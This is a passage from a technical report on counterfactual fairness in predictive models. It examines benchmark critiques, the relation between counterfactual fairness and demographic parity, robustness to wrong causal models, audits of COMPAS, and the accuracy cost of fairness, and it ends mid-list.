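Another argument Rosenblatt and Witter make for the listings concerns individuals. They propose that a fair algorithm should preserve group ordering. If one student ranks above another in the same protected group according to the original, unfair labels, the fair predictions should rank them the same way. They argue that this makes an algorithm more transparent and easier to trust, since unexplained reordering could hide new biases.

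The listings meet this requirement by design, because neither can change the order of students within a group. Within each group, Listing 1 multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant, and Listing 2 keeps each student's percentile.

Proposition 9 of the paper states that counterfactual fairness sometimes conflicts with this requirement. In the example, height is the protected attribute. Tall people get twice as much out of their charisma when they network as short people do, and employability is networking plus problem solving:

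| | Problem solving | Charisma | Employability if short | Employability if tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 10 = 14 |

Person 1 is ahead if both are short, but Person 2 is ahead if both are tall. The printed proof stops here, although it has described only the outcome and not a predictor. To complete it, suppose that there are short and tall people with each of these two profiles, and that a predictor uses problem solving and charisma, which height does not affect. The predictor gives each profile one score, whatever the person's height. Keeping the order among short people requires a higher score for the first profile, while keeping it among tall people requires a higher score for the second, so no predictor of this kind can do both.

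Silva objects that the example involves dependencies between people, which counterfactual fairness does not consider. This objection seems too strong to me, because although a ranking compares people, the predictor can still score each of them separately, and the conflict remains.

In his other, better objection, he asks which unfair labels the fair predictions are supposed to follow. If these labels are the true outcomes, no predictor can reproduce their order unless A and X determine the outcome exactly. The example has this problem too, because its only observed feature besides height is networking, which carries no information about problem solving. Even a model with no fairness constraint would therefore rank Person 2 above Person 1 when both are short.

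The example also weakens the case for preserving the original order. Rosenblatt and Witter reason that a person who does better than another under the same unfair conditions should also do better once those conditions are gone. But being short takes one point from Person 1 and five from Person 2. Without the penalty Person 2 would be ahead, so an algorithm that kept the original order would keep part of the disadvantage. Preserving the order is harmless when unfairness affects everyone in a group equally, like the half-point penalty in the test-score example, but a fair correction may have to change the order when some members are affected more than others.

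### The rankings of 40 students

To compare how the algorithms treat individuals, Rosenblatt and Witter picked 40 black men at random from the law school data and ranked them by each of the six predictors. Their plot has a row of 40 points for each predictor, with lines connecting neighbouring rows. The lines between the Full model and the two listings run straight because all three rank the men in the same order. The lines between the three levels cross in many places. The researchers were surprised that Level 2 disagreed so much with the listings, since Level 2 and both listings appeared to satisfy demographic parity.

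Silva answers that neither half of the plot is surprising. The listings are increasing functions of the Full model's predictions within each group, so they have to agree with it. The levels use different information from the data, and where the data predict grades poorly, predictors with different information will rank people differently, so strong agreement would have been surprising.

This works well for Level 2. The Full model weights GPA and LSAT by how well they predict first-year grades, while Level 2 weights them by how well they measure knowledge, so a student with a high GPA and a low LSAT score can easily swap ranks with a student who has the opposite record. It does not work for a linear version of Level 3, which differs from the Full model only by a constant within each group and so should rank the 40 men in exactly the same order. The crossed lines in the benchmark's Level 3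 row are another sign that its Level 3 is not the original Fair Add.

Silva then repeated the experiment without any counterfactually fair predictor. He trained a Full model on half of the students and drew 40 black students from the other half. He applied Listing 2 separately to the Full model's predictions and to the students' true first-year grades, which serve as an oracle because no real predictor could use them. If the order that Listing 2 preserves had special value, the two rankings should agree.

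The two versions of Listing 2 agreed poorly in all three samples of 40 students that Silva plotted. Each version necessarily matched its own starting point, but the lines between the two versions crossed in many places. Silva concludes that the rank correlation is relatively weak and doubts there is much value in following the order of any particular unfair predictor.

The original study's errors show roughly how weak the predictions are. An RMSE 7–9% below that of a constant guess corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between predicted and actual grades. If both follow bell curves, then for two students picked at random, the one with the higher prediction gets the higher grade about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure would be lower for two students of the same race, because the model could not use the average difference between races to tell them apart.

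Silva's re-run removes the main reason to see the levels' different rankings as a defect. It does not show that the levels rank students better than the listings do, because it would have made almost any predictor look bad. Rosenblatt and Witter's observation still matters to applicants, because two predictors can have similar errors and satisfy the same group criterion, yet a student near the cut-off may get in under only one of them.

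## Is counterfactual fairness the same as demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter argued in 2023 that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are "basically" equivalent, with one theorem for each direction. If they are right, nobody needs a causal model to check counterfactual fairness, because checking demographic parity takes only the predictions and each person's group. Some later work treats the equivalence as settled. For example, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites the two theorems and concludes that counterfactual fairness has the same failings as demographic parity.

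Counterfactual fairness is not the same as demographic parity. Under common assumptions, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, but a predictor can satisfy parity under the same assumptions and still be counterfactually unfair.

### What the 2017 supplement proved

Kusner and colleagues discuss parity in the supplement to their original paper. In their example, A affects a feature X, so a predictor that uses X alone need not satisfy parity. But if X = αA + e, where the error e is independent of A, a predictor that uses only e has the same distribution in every group. Parity then follows from the causal assumptions, so data that violate parity are evidence against those assumptions.

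Lemma 2 generalises this. A predictor satisfies parity if it meets two conditions:

- A and X exactly determine every latent variable that the predictor uses.
- Given those latent variables, every observed variable that the predictor uses is independent of A.

The lemma also requires the latent variables to be independent of A. The supplement assumes this in the discussion but doesn't state it in the lemma.

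Level 3 meets the conditions because subtraction recovers the errors exactly. At Level 2, A and X give only a distribution for the latent variable, so the conditions are not met and parity can fail. Suppose a single score equals −0.5A + K + noise, where K has variance 1 and the noise has variance 1 when A = 0 but 3 when A = 1. After adding back the 0.5 subtracted when A = 1, the posterior mean of K is half the score when A = 0 and a quarter of it when A = 1. These estimates average zero in both groups, but their standard deviations are 0.71 when A = 0 and 0.50 when A = 1. About 7.9% of the A = 0 group and 2.3% of the A = 1 group would exceed a cut-off of 1.

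K itself is independent of A here, so a predictor defined on K is counterfactually fair. The reported averages are not, because the model gives the same score less weight when A = 1. In the earlier example with two scores, the noise was the same in both groups, so this problem did not arise.

### From fairness to parity

Rosenblatt and Witter's Theorem 5 states that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The proof has three steps:

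1. **Start from the definition.** Among people with features x and attribute a, the prediction has the same distribution whether we set A to a or to a′.
2. **Average over the group.** Weighting each x by how common it is in group a gives P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | A = a).
3. **Use independence.** If U is independent of A, we can drop the condition A = a from both sides. The left side is then the distribution of predictions in group a, and the right side is the distribution in group a′.

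The third step is the most important. Before it, the right side describes the predictions that group a would have received under a′, which nobody can observe. Independence lets us replace them with the real predictions of group a′.

Rosenblatt and Witter give two reasons for assuming independence. The first is that, by definition, no observed variable causes a latent one. The second is that nothing causes A in any of the causal models they knew of, although they note that the definition does not explicitly require this. The second reason is based on published examples, which were often deliberately simple.

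The third step assumes that the features a person would have under each value of A are independent of the person's actual A, an assumption statisticians call ignorability. A randomised trial guarantees this because it assigns the treatment at random. Nobody randomises race or sex, so a modeller has to argue that the assumption holds.

Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, prove the same implication for Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions. In their model, sex affects the choice of department, and both affect admission. The proof still works if a hidden cause, such as an applicant's preparation, affects both department and admission. It requires only that sex share no hidden cause with the other variables. Since Berkeley admitted men at a rate almost ten percentage points higher than women, its decisions were not counterfactually fair under this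 model, whether or not any department discriminated.

Many people would find that verdict too harsh. The 2017 supplement gives a path-dependent version of the definition, which can treat the choice of department as acceptable. Bhadane and colleagues show that, without hidden causes, testing this version amounts to checking whether admission is independent of sex within each department. A university could pass that test and still be far from parity, so Theorem 5 does not extend to path-dependent fairness.

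Where the theorem applies, a violation of parity means that either the predictor is unfair or an assumption is false, as with Level 3 in Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmark.

### When a fair predictor violates parity

A counterfactually fair predictor may use a cause of A, so its average prediction can differ between groups. In the earlier example about the mother's race, the averages for the two groups of children differed by 0.64.

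Parity can also fail because A shares causes with the features. In the United States, a child's race at birth is correlated with the family's education, income and neighbourhood. Fawkes and colleagues therefore do not assume ignorability for race in any population, but they accept it as an approximation for sex at birth, which is close to random.

Even then, a counterfactually fair predictor can violate demographic parity because of how people were selected into the data. In the applicant's equation, X = −0.5A + U, U is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in the whole population. If the data include only people who scored above 0, those with A = 0 needed U above 0, while those with A = 1 needed U above 0.5 to overcome the penalty. U therefore averages 0.80 among the included people with A = 0 and 1.14 among those with A = 1. A predictor equal to U is counterfactually fair to every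 person in the data, but its average differs by 0.34 between the two groups, which violates parity.

Fawkes and colleagues proved a general version of this a few months before Rosenblatt and Witter's first draft. They assume that ignorability holds in the whole population. Every truly counterfactually fair predictor then satisfies parity in the data set if and only if ignorability also holds among the people selected. A census or a random sample would meet this condition. Otherwise, the effects of selection would have to cancel exactly, which is hard to argue for in practice.

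Law school applicants are neither the whole population nor a random sample of it. Some of the men who applied might never have taken the entrance exam if they had been born female, because society might have steered them away from law. In that case, if the male applicants had been born female, they would not as a group have resembled the women who applied.

A modeller who assumes independence will get parity on the data even if the assumption is false. In the example with selection, the average scores are 0.80 and 0.64, so subtracting group averages corrects for a penalty of 0.16, when the actual penalty is 0.5. The corrected predictions have equal averages but still contain most of the penalty. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that in many settings such a method achieves only parity, with no extra causal meaning.

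### From parity to fairness

Theorem 4 states the converse, that any predictor satisfying parity can be modified into a counterfactually fair one. The proof treats the predictor's output as a latent variable, u, and defines a new predictor that returns u, so its predictions are the same as the original's. Parity makes u independent of A, as a latent variable should be, and changing A while holding u fixed doesn't change the new predictor's output.

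An absurd predictor illustrates the effect of the renaming. Let Ŷ = X for people with A = 0 and Ŷ = −(X + 0.5) for people with A = 1. Under the applicant's equation, Ŷ equals U in the first group and −U in the second. If the distribution of U is symmetric around zero, the predictor satisfies demographic parity, even though it ranks people with A = 1 in reverse order of U. The applicant, with U = 1.0, gets −1.0 but would have got 1.0 with A = 0.

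Calling the output u amounts to adopting a different causal model, in which X = u when A = 0 and X = −0.5 − u when A = 1. This is the rival model from the start of the report, which fits the data as well as the original. Under it, the backwards ranking is counterfactually fair. Theorem 4 therefore depends mainly on choosing a causal model to suit the predictor.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge this, citing a 2022 result by Nilforoshan and colleagues that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness for a given predictor and causal model. They explain that their own theorem covers an analyst who has only the predictor and can choose the causal model. On that reading, the theorem is true but weak, since it shows only that every predictor that satisfies parity is counterfactually fair under some causal model.

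Silva argues instead that, given a predictor that satisfies parity, an adversary can pick a causal model that explains the data equally well but makes the predictor unfair. Except in trivial cases, such as predicting the same number for everyone, both claims can be true at once. Parity therefore does not determine whether a predictor is counterfactually fair. Silva also objects that, since the modified predictor is identical to the original, its fairness cannot depend on whether its designer imagined a latent variable.

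### Silva's counterexample

Silva's main counterexample grants ignorability and still breaks the link from parity to fairness. Every person has two potential scores, X₀ if A = 0 and X₁ if A = 1, and we only ever see one of them. Let both be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between them. (Silva's simplified formula uses means of 1, but it is correct only for means of 0.)

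The predictor standardises the score within each group, essentially as Rosenblatt and Witter's Listing 1 does. Here the scores already have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, so the prediction equals the score and demographic parity holds.

Consider a person with A = 0 and a score of 2, whose prediction is 2. For someone like this, the score under A = 1 is normally distributed with mean 2ρ = 1 and variance 1 − ρ² = 0.75. The counterfactual prediction has the same distribution, so the predictor is unfair. The result depends entirely on ρ:

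| Correlation ρ | Counterfactual prediction | Chance that it is at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exactly 2 | 100% |
| 0.5 | Normal, mean 1, variance 0.75 | 12% |
| 0 | Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | 2% |
| −1 | Exactly −2 | 0% |

The actual and counterfactual predictions match only when ρ = 1. We can't determine ρ from data or an experiment, and the same is true of the errors in Fair Add.

In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021), a causal model works like a rule for matching the members of one group with counterparts in the other, provided nothing confounds A with the features. Counterfactual fairness compares each person with their own counterparts, while demographic parity compares the two groups as wholes. The same two groups can be matched in many ways.

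Demographic parity can be enough for counterfactual fairness if the causal assumptions are strong and the predictor is simple. Suppose the applicant's equation is correct and a school considers only formulas of the form wX + cA. Equal group averages require c = 0.5w, which gives w(X + 0.5A) = wU, a counterfactually fair predictor. Silva works through a similar linear case and points out that the result depends on the causal assumptions. Parity would no longer ensure counterfactual fairness if each value of A had its own error term.

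A predictor can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair even when the causal model is known and correct. The earlier applicant with two scores has A = 1 and residuals of 1.0 and 1.5. Suppose a school predicts from the first residual for people with A = 0 and from the second for people with A = 1. Both residuals have the same distribution, so parity holds. But this applicant gets 1.5 and would have got 1.0 with A = 0.

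### Which group measure matches depends on the source of bias

Parity is not always the right group measure to compare with. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that the matching measure depends on how the bias entered the data. They consider three cases:

- **Measurement error.** Race affects which crimes the authorities prosecute, but not who commits them. Counterfactual fairness then corresponds to demographic parity.
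- **Selection on the outcome.** Both disease and socioeconomic status affect who has lab tests, and the data include only people who had them. The matching measure is equalised odds, which requires that among people with the same outcome, predictions have the same distribution in every group.
- **Selection on the features.** A bank has data only on its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and their group. The matching measure is calibration, which requires that among people with the same prediction, the outcome is equally common in every group.

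They tested this on the Adult census data with an artificial protected attribute, assigned at random, that changed many people's recorded race. They then added each bias in turn and measured the gaps between groups for a counterfactually fair predictor:

| Bias added | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
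| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the predicted measure is close to zero. With either kind of selection, the fair predictor misses demographic parity by more than 0.13, which fits the argument of Fawkes and colleagues.

Anthis and Veitch claim that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a particular group measure in each case, so that a predictor meeting that measure is also counterfactually fair. They assume that nothing in the model causes A, and that once A is known, only the features it does not affect carry information about the outcome. They also assume faithfulness, meaning that no causal effects cancel out exactly. This last assumption limits the result considerably, because within-group rescaling works by cancelling the effect of A on the predictions, so a predictor built to satisfy parity violates faithfulness by design. Silva's counterexample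 also violates it, since A changes individual scores but leaves their distribution the same.

### Parity among people of equal ability

In their 2026 model, Generali Lince and colleagues found a version of parity that is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. It requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same value of a latent variable V, such as a student's ability. They assume that V is independent of A and can be recovered from A and X, and they draw fresh noise for each counterfactual record.

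The fresh noise removes the unknown correlation in Silva's example. A student's counterfactual record becomes a random draw from the records of students in the other group with the same ability, and the data can show what those records look like. The untestable assumptions in the causal model are now that V is the right latent variable and that A does not affect it, and someone still has to justify them.

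This condition is stricter than ordinary parity. Averaging it over V gives ordinary parity, but ordinary parity doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. In one simulation, the main feature rose with ability in one group and fell with ability in the other. A correction for ordinary parity gave high predictions to the most able members of one group and the least able members of the other. It removed the overall gap between the groups but left 25% of the original model's counterfactual unfairness.

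The following table sets out which direction holds under which assumptions.

| Assumptions | Does fairness imply parity? | Does parity imply fairness? |
|---|---|---|
| Latent variables independent of A in the data, and no causes of A among the inputs | Yes | No |
| A shares causes with the inputs, selection depends on A and the features, or the predictor uses causes of A | Not in general | No |
| A correct additive model with a shared error, and a linear predictor using A and one score | Yes | Yes |
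| Measurement error as in Anthis and Veitch, with no effects that cancel | Yes | Yes |
| V known and independent of A, with fresh noise | Yes | Only if parity holds at every value of V |
| The analyst may choose any causal model that suits the predictor | Depends on the model chosen | Yes, but trivially |

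## What happens when the causal model is wrong?

Two causal models can agree with all the data anyone could collect and still disagree about what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose a researcher could assign the protected attribute A at random. In a very large trial, 60% of people pass a test when A = 0 and 40% pass when A = 1. Both of these models predict exactly those results:

| Type of person | Model 1 | Model 2 |
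|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | 40% | 0% |
| Passes only if A = 0 | 20% | 60% |
| Passes only if A = 1 | 0% | 40% |
| Fails either way | 40% | 0% |

Of the people with A = 1 who failed, a third would have passed with A = 0 under Model 1, and all of them would have under Model 2. A larger trial would measure the two pass rates more precisely, but it would never show the same person's result under both values of A, so it could not distinguish between the models.

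The statistician Philip Dawid calls assumptions of this kind metaphysical. Silva shares his dislike of counterfactuals in problems that don't need them, but notes that even Dawid accepts some problems need them. For those problems, Silva would like more work that reports the range of answers the data allow.

The missing counterfactuals also make it hard to measure whether a predictor is fair. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (2023) points out that simulated records, such as those Kusner and colleagues used, are hard to verify. It scores predictors on individual fairness instead, which is a different property from counterfactual fairness.

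### Which assumptions can the data test?

Some mistakes in a causal model do show up in data. The three levels differ in which ones.

| | Data can count against | No data can settle |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | The claim that A does not affect a feature, if the feature differs between otherwise comparable groups | Whether A raises the feature for some people and lowers it for others, so that the changes cancel out |
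| **Level 2** | The assumed distribution of each feature, and the claim that the latent variable accounts for the correlations between features | Whether a person's latent variable would be the same if A changed |
| **Level 3** | The form of each equation, and the independence of the residuals from A | Whether a person's errors would be the same if A changed |

The Level 2 test is weaker than it looks when there are few features. The law school model uses three weights on knowledge to fit the three correlations between GPA, LSAT and first-year average. It can therefore reproduce almost any set of positive correlations, whether or not the three scores have a single common cause. With a fourth measure of knowledge, the data could contradict the claim that they do.

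Level 3 is the easiest to catch out, as the dependent residuals in Rosenblatt and Witter's benchmark showed.

### Approximate fairness under several models

If experts cannot agree on a causal model, a school could ask for a predictor that is fair under every model they propose. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) lists three things the experts might disagree about: whether an arrow belongs in the graph, how much of a feature is signal and how much is noise, and which effects of A count as unfair. For example, a strict meritocrat might say that a student's study hours should stay the same in the counterfactual, even if race affects them.

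Requiring exact fairness under every model is too strict. Each new model adds constraints, and in the limit only a constant prediction meets them all. Even with just two models, the prediction may have to be the same for every score if one of them makes every counterfactual score possible, as normally distributed noise does.

Russell and colleagues therefore allow small changes. A predictor f has (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness if

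P(|f(X_a, a) − f(X_a′, a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ

for every person and every other value a′ of the attribute. X_a′ is the features the person would have had with A = a′. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a person's prediction must change by no more than 0.1, with a probability of at least 95%. A deterministic model gives each person only one counterfactual for each a′, so it needs no δ. Setting both numbers to zero gives the strict version of the original definition.

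An error in the causal model changes the counterfactual score of the applicant from the first example, who has A = 1 and a score of 0.5. Suppose the average scores of the two groups are half a point apart. One expert thinks that A causes the whole gap, while another thinks that A causes only 0.3 points and that the rest comes from poorer schools in the areas where the group happens to live. With A = 0, the applicant would score 1.0 according to the first expert and 0.8 according to the second. The output of a predictor of the form w(X + cA) would therefore change by w × |c − 0.5| under the first model and w × |c − 0.3| under the second.

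The last column gives each formula's error if the first expert is right, the outcome is U, and the groups are the same size. Each formula includes an added constant that makes its average correct.

| Predictor | Change, first expert | Change, second expert | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + 0.5A | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| X + 0.4A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 × (X + 0.4A) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

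Limiting the change to 0.1 adds almost no error, because the school can compromise between the experts. To get down to 0.05, it has to halve every prediction, and the error rises tenfold. If no change is allowed, the school has to make the same prediction for everyone.

The second row is also the average of the two experts' fair predictors, X + 0.5A and X + 0.3A. Russell and colleagues warn against averaging because the result can be unfair under every model considered, as it is here.

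Their training method, Multi-World Fairness, has four steps:

1. Fit each candidate model to the data.
2. Use each model to generate counterfactual records for the people in the training set.
3. Train a predictor to minimise its ordinary prediction error plus λ times a penalty. For each person and each model, the penalty is max{0, |change in prediction| − ε}, so with ε = 0.1 a change of 0.15 adds 0.05 and a change of 0.08 adds nothing.
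4. Repeat with different values of λ and keep the smallest one that meets the fairness condition.

The finished predictor takes only X and A as inputs, so unlike Fair K, it does not have to infer anyone's latent variables when it makes a prediction.

Russell and colleagues tested their method on two data sets. For the law school data, they included only black and white students and required fairness under both the Level 2 and Level 3 models. As they reduced ε, the predictor became less accurate. The loss in accuracy could not be large here, since even the Full model in the original study was only slightly better than a constant guess.

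The second data set was ProPublica's COMPAS records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task was to predict who would reoffend. Both causal models included latent variables for juvenile and adult criminality, but their arrows differed. At small values of δ, a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network both did much better than a constant prediction and approached the accuracy of an unconstrained model as ε grew. The logistic regression reached the neural network's accuracy at an ε of about 0.13 and a δ of 0.5. That standard is loose because it allows a prediction to change by more than 0.13 in up to half of a defendant's possible counterfactuals.

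Russell and colleagues also relaxed the definition in their experiments by choosing λ so that the condition held for 95% of people.

*Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) offers another way to combine several models into one fair prediction. Both methods need someone to list the candidate models first, and neither will correct an error that every model on the list contains.

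### How much could a hidden cause matter?

A modeller may have only one candidate model and still suspect that it leaves something out. Kilbertus and colleagues provide a sensitivity analysis for this situation. They start with an additive error model, Model A, in which the errors are independent of one another. Model B has the same graph but lets the errors be correlated, as they would be if two features shared an unmeasured cause. The analysis goes as follows:

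1. Build a counterfactually fair predictor under Model A.
2. Choose p_max, the strongest correlation between errors that seems plausible.
3. For correlations between −p_max and p_max, fit Model B and work out how unfair the predictor from step 1 would be if Model B were true.
4. Report the largest value.

With two correlated errors, a short series of formulas gives the maximum. With more than two, a computer has to search for it using gradients.

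A version of the two-score example shows where the unfairness comes from. Suppose that

Score 1 = −0.5A + e₁

Score 2 = 0.6 × Score 1 + e₂

where both errors have variance 1 and the groups are equally large. The modeller knows that A has no direct effect on score 2, so they compute its residual by regressing score 2 on score 1 alone. But private tutoring raises both errors and gives them a correlation of p. The regression credits score 1 with part of the effect of tutoring, and the slope comes out as 0.6 + 0.94p. The residual now subtracts too much of score 1, which A affects, so changing A shifts the residual by 0.47p.

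For a predictor that gives this residual a weight of 1, the shift is 0.05 points when p = 0.1 and 0.24 points when p = 0.5. A modeller who set p_max at 0.5 would report 0.24 points, almost half the original penalty.

Kilbertus and colleagues applied the analysis to the law school data and to a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. Baselines with no causal correction were less fair than the counterfactually fair predictor at every strength of confounding the researchers tried. This suggests that a somewhat wrong causal model can still be better than none. However, the worst-case unfairness always grows with p_max, which the modeller has to choose by judgement.

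In the linear example, the modeller could have detected the problem by comparing the two groups' residuals, and avoided it by including A in the second regression, which leaves a residual that A does not affect. Neither step works if the hidden cause is related to A. The two experts who disagreed about poorer schools faced this problem, because the groups' averages are half a point apart whichever expert is right.

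*Causal fairness under unobserved confounding* (2023) notes that Kilbertus and colleagues allow for hidden confounding only between the features. It covers other kinds of hidden confounding and trains predictors to stay fair despite them, but by causal measures of fairness other than counterfactual fairness.

### Who gets into the data?

The way people enter a data set can also make a latent variable depend on A. Imagine 1,000 men and 1,000 women who might apply to law school. Half of each group has high ability, so ability is independent of sex. Society discourages women from applying, and it discourages the less able women most:

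| | High-ability people who apply | Low-ability people who apply | Total applicants | Share with high ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 600 | 67% |
| Women | 300 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 350 | 86% |

Among the applicants, ability is no longer independent of sex. As in the earlier example of people selected by score, a Level 2 or Level 3 model that assumes independence would correct too little for any bias against women in the entrance exam.

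Fawkes and colleagues work out when selection does no harm. In this example, it would do none if women's application rate were the same fraction of men's at every level of ability. If that fraction were half, 200 high-ability and 100 low-ability women would apply, so 67% of the female applicants would have high ability, the same as among the male applicants.

They also derive a test that can sometimes prove that selection has done harm. Overall, 35% of the women and 60% of the men applied, a ratio of 0.583. If selection were proportional, each type of woman would apply at 0.583 times the rate of the corresponding men, so no type could apply at a rate above 58.3%. But 60% of the high-ability women applied, so selection cannot have been proportional.

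The limit is 0.475 for the Adult census data, which include everyone in the census source who meets fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100. A woman who meets these rules is included with probability 1, far above the limit. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that no model with independent errors can give the right counterfactuals for sex in these data. The limit is 0.753 for the law school data and 0.421 for German Credit, another data set that fairness researchers often use. Both could have the same problem even if they stayed under their limits, because the test detects only extreme cases.

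A school might try to avoid the problem by asking only what would happen if the applicant's sex had been different at the moment of application. Fawkes and colleagues argue that GPA and LSAT scores come before that moment, so they would have to stay the same. Fairness through unawareness would then pass automatically, and the three levels would have no penalty to remove.

### Reporting a range instead of a single answer

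In the trial at the start of this section, the two models gave the lowest and highest possible answers. Of the people with A = 1 who failed, the share who would have passed with A = 0 could be anywhere from a third to all of them, given the data. This range is less convenient than a single number, but it doesn't depend on choosing between the models.

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) extend the idea to data with several variables. They learn a causal graph from the data and remove arrows that contradict background knowledge. They then replace each hidden cause with a variable that has a limited number of possible values, and prove that this loses nothing when all the observed variables are categorical. An algorithm draws thousands of combinations of hidden causes and equations that fit the data, computes the fairness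 measure for each, and reports the interval containing the middle 95% of the results.

In a simulation with 50,000 records of four yes-or-no variables, the intervals contained the true value for all three effects they tested. The researchers then audited the COMPAS risk score. This table gives the change in a woman's chance of a high score, above 5 out of 10, if she had been a man:

| Woman's record | Change in the chance of a high score |
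|---|---|
| Up to two prior offences, misdemeanour charge | +8 to +47 points |
| Up to two prior offences, felony charge | −6 to +31 points |
| More than two prior offences, misdemeanour charge | −36 to +7 points |
| More than two prior offences, felony charge | −41 to −2 points |

Two of the four intervals include zero, and all of them are more than 35 percentage points wide. An audit based on a single model would have given one figure in each row without showing how uncertain it was.

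The intervals are not absolute limits. Even when models fit the data equally well, the sampling method draws some more often than others, which affects where the middle 95% falls. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

The intervals also depend on the graph. The learned graph had no path from race to the COMPAS score, so changing a defendant's race in the model could not change the score. By that measure the score is counterfactually fair, although African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. Under this graph, the whole gap comes from causes that race and the score share, such as where people live. Rho and colleagues argue that a gap of this kind should still count as unfair.

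### What if the graph itself is uncertain?

Valério and colleagues reached a very different result for race using COMPAS data. They resampled the data 100 times, ran a causal discovery algorithm on each sample, and kept every graph that fitted rather than relying on one. For each graph, they fitted a linear causal model, used it to generate counterfactual records, and counted how many of a classifier's predictions changed.

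The only background knowledge was that race, age and sex come before the other variables and do not affect one another, which left 352 possible causal graphs. The audit covered three classifiers that predicted reoffending without using race as an input. Of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend, between 27% and 42%, depending on the classifier, would have received the opposite prediction if they had been black. For each classifier, the 95% interval for this share across the graphs was less than five percentage points wide.

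Rho and colleagues audited the COMPAS score itself, while Valério and colleagues audited new classifiers they had trained. But the conflict between their results probably has more to do with the arrows in their causal models. If race affects a person's criminal record, changing race changes the record and therefore the prediction, but if race and the record only share causes, changing race affects neither the record nor the prediction.

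A narrow interval can therefore be misleading, as a simulation by Valério and colleagues demonstrates. They had 1,000 records with a protected attribute and two features, and they audited a logistic regression under different restrictions on the graph:

| Restriction on the graph | Unfavourable predictions that changed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0–60% |
| A comes before both features | 58% | 50–67% |
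| A may not affect the first feature | 0.4% | 0–7% |

The second and third rows are both fairly precise but lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier. The intervals measure disagreement among the graphs the auditor allows, so they can't show whether that restriction is bad. The method also assumes that there are no hidden causes, while Kilbertus and colleagues set out to study the possibility that there are.

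Some disagreements about the graph may never be resolved. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) treats them as differences in worldview and measures their consequences. Álvarez simulated two loan officers with the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 applicants. Their causal models differed only in that the first officer's included an arrow for a direct effect of gender on credit risk. Both officers judged the same 300 applicants and approved anyone with at least a 70% predicted chance of being a good risk.

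| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 44% |
| Men approved | 83% | 61% |
| Gap in approvals | −59 points | −17 points |
| Gap if everyone were a woman or everyone a man | −15 points | +4 points |

The officers disagreed about 65 of the 300 applicants, or 22%. The 70% cut-off may have exaggerated the disagreement, because many predictions are likely to fall close to 70%, which is also the overall share of good risks.

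The two officers' models were about equally accurate, so accuracy would not have helped the bank choose between them. Given one good risk and one bad risk at random, the first officer's model gave the good one the higher score 56.3% of the time and the second officer's 55.5%, both only a little better than the 50% expected by chance.

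## How much accuracy must be given up, and can later methods recover it?

A counterfactually fair predictor can lose accuracy for two reasons. First, the criterion requires the same prediction for a person in the actual and counterfactual cases, even when the protected attribute A affects the outcome and the expected outcomes therefore differ. Second, a level may discard information that the criterion allows. Level 1, for example, drops a test score if A affects it, including the information in it that doesn't depend on A. A better method can recover the second loss, but recovering the first would violate the criterion.

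Suppose the applicant's score still follows X = −0.5A + U, where U has variance 1, and the school wants to predict

Y = U − 0.4A + noise

A quarter of the applicants have A = 1. The table uses mean squared error (MSE), the square of the RMSE, because the two losses can then be added.

| Predictor | Formula | MSE above the best unconstrained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Best unconstrained | X + 0.1A | 0 |
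| Best counterfactually fair | U − 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Level 1 | −0.1 for everyone | 1.03 |

Only 0.03 of Level 1's loss is due to the fairness criterion. The other 1.00 comes from ignoring variation in U, which a fair predictor may use. Level 2 can waste information too, as in the earlier example where the second test also rewarded careful reading.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, derived a general formula for the unavoidable loss. For squared error and two groups, it is

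Var(A) × E[D(U)²]

where D(U) is the difference that A makes to the expected outcome of people with the same U. Here that is 0.1875 × 0.4² = 0.03. For a yes-or-no outcome, with cross-entropy as the measure of error, the loss is the mutual information between A and Y given U, which is how much A still reveals about the outcome once U is known.

As in the original study, a school that thinks Y is biased may not want this loss back.

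### Correcting a finished predictor

Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, start with an ordinary predictor and change it as little as possible. They make two corrections:

1. Keep the applicant's features fixed and average the predictions over the values of A, weighted by how common each value is. Applicants with the same test score now get the same prediction.
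2. Average the result again, over the features the applicant has and those they would have had under each other value of A.

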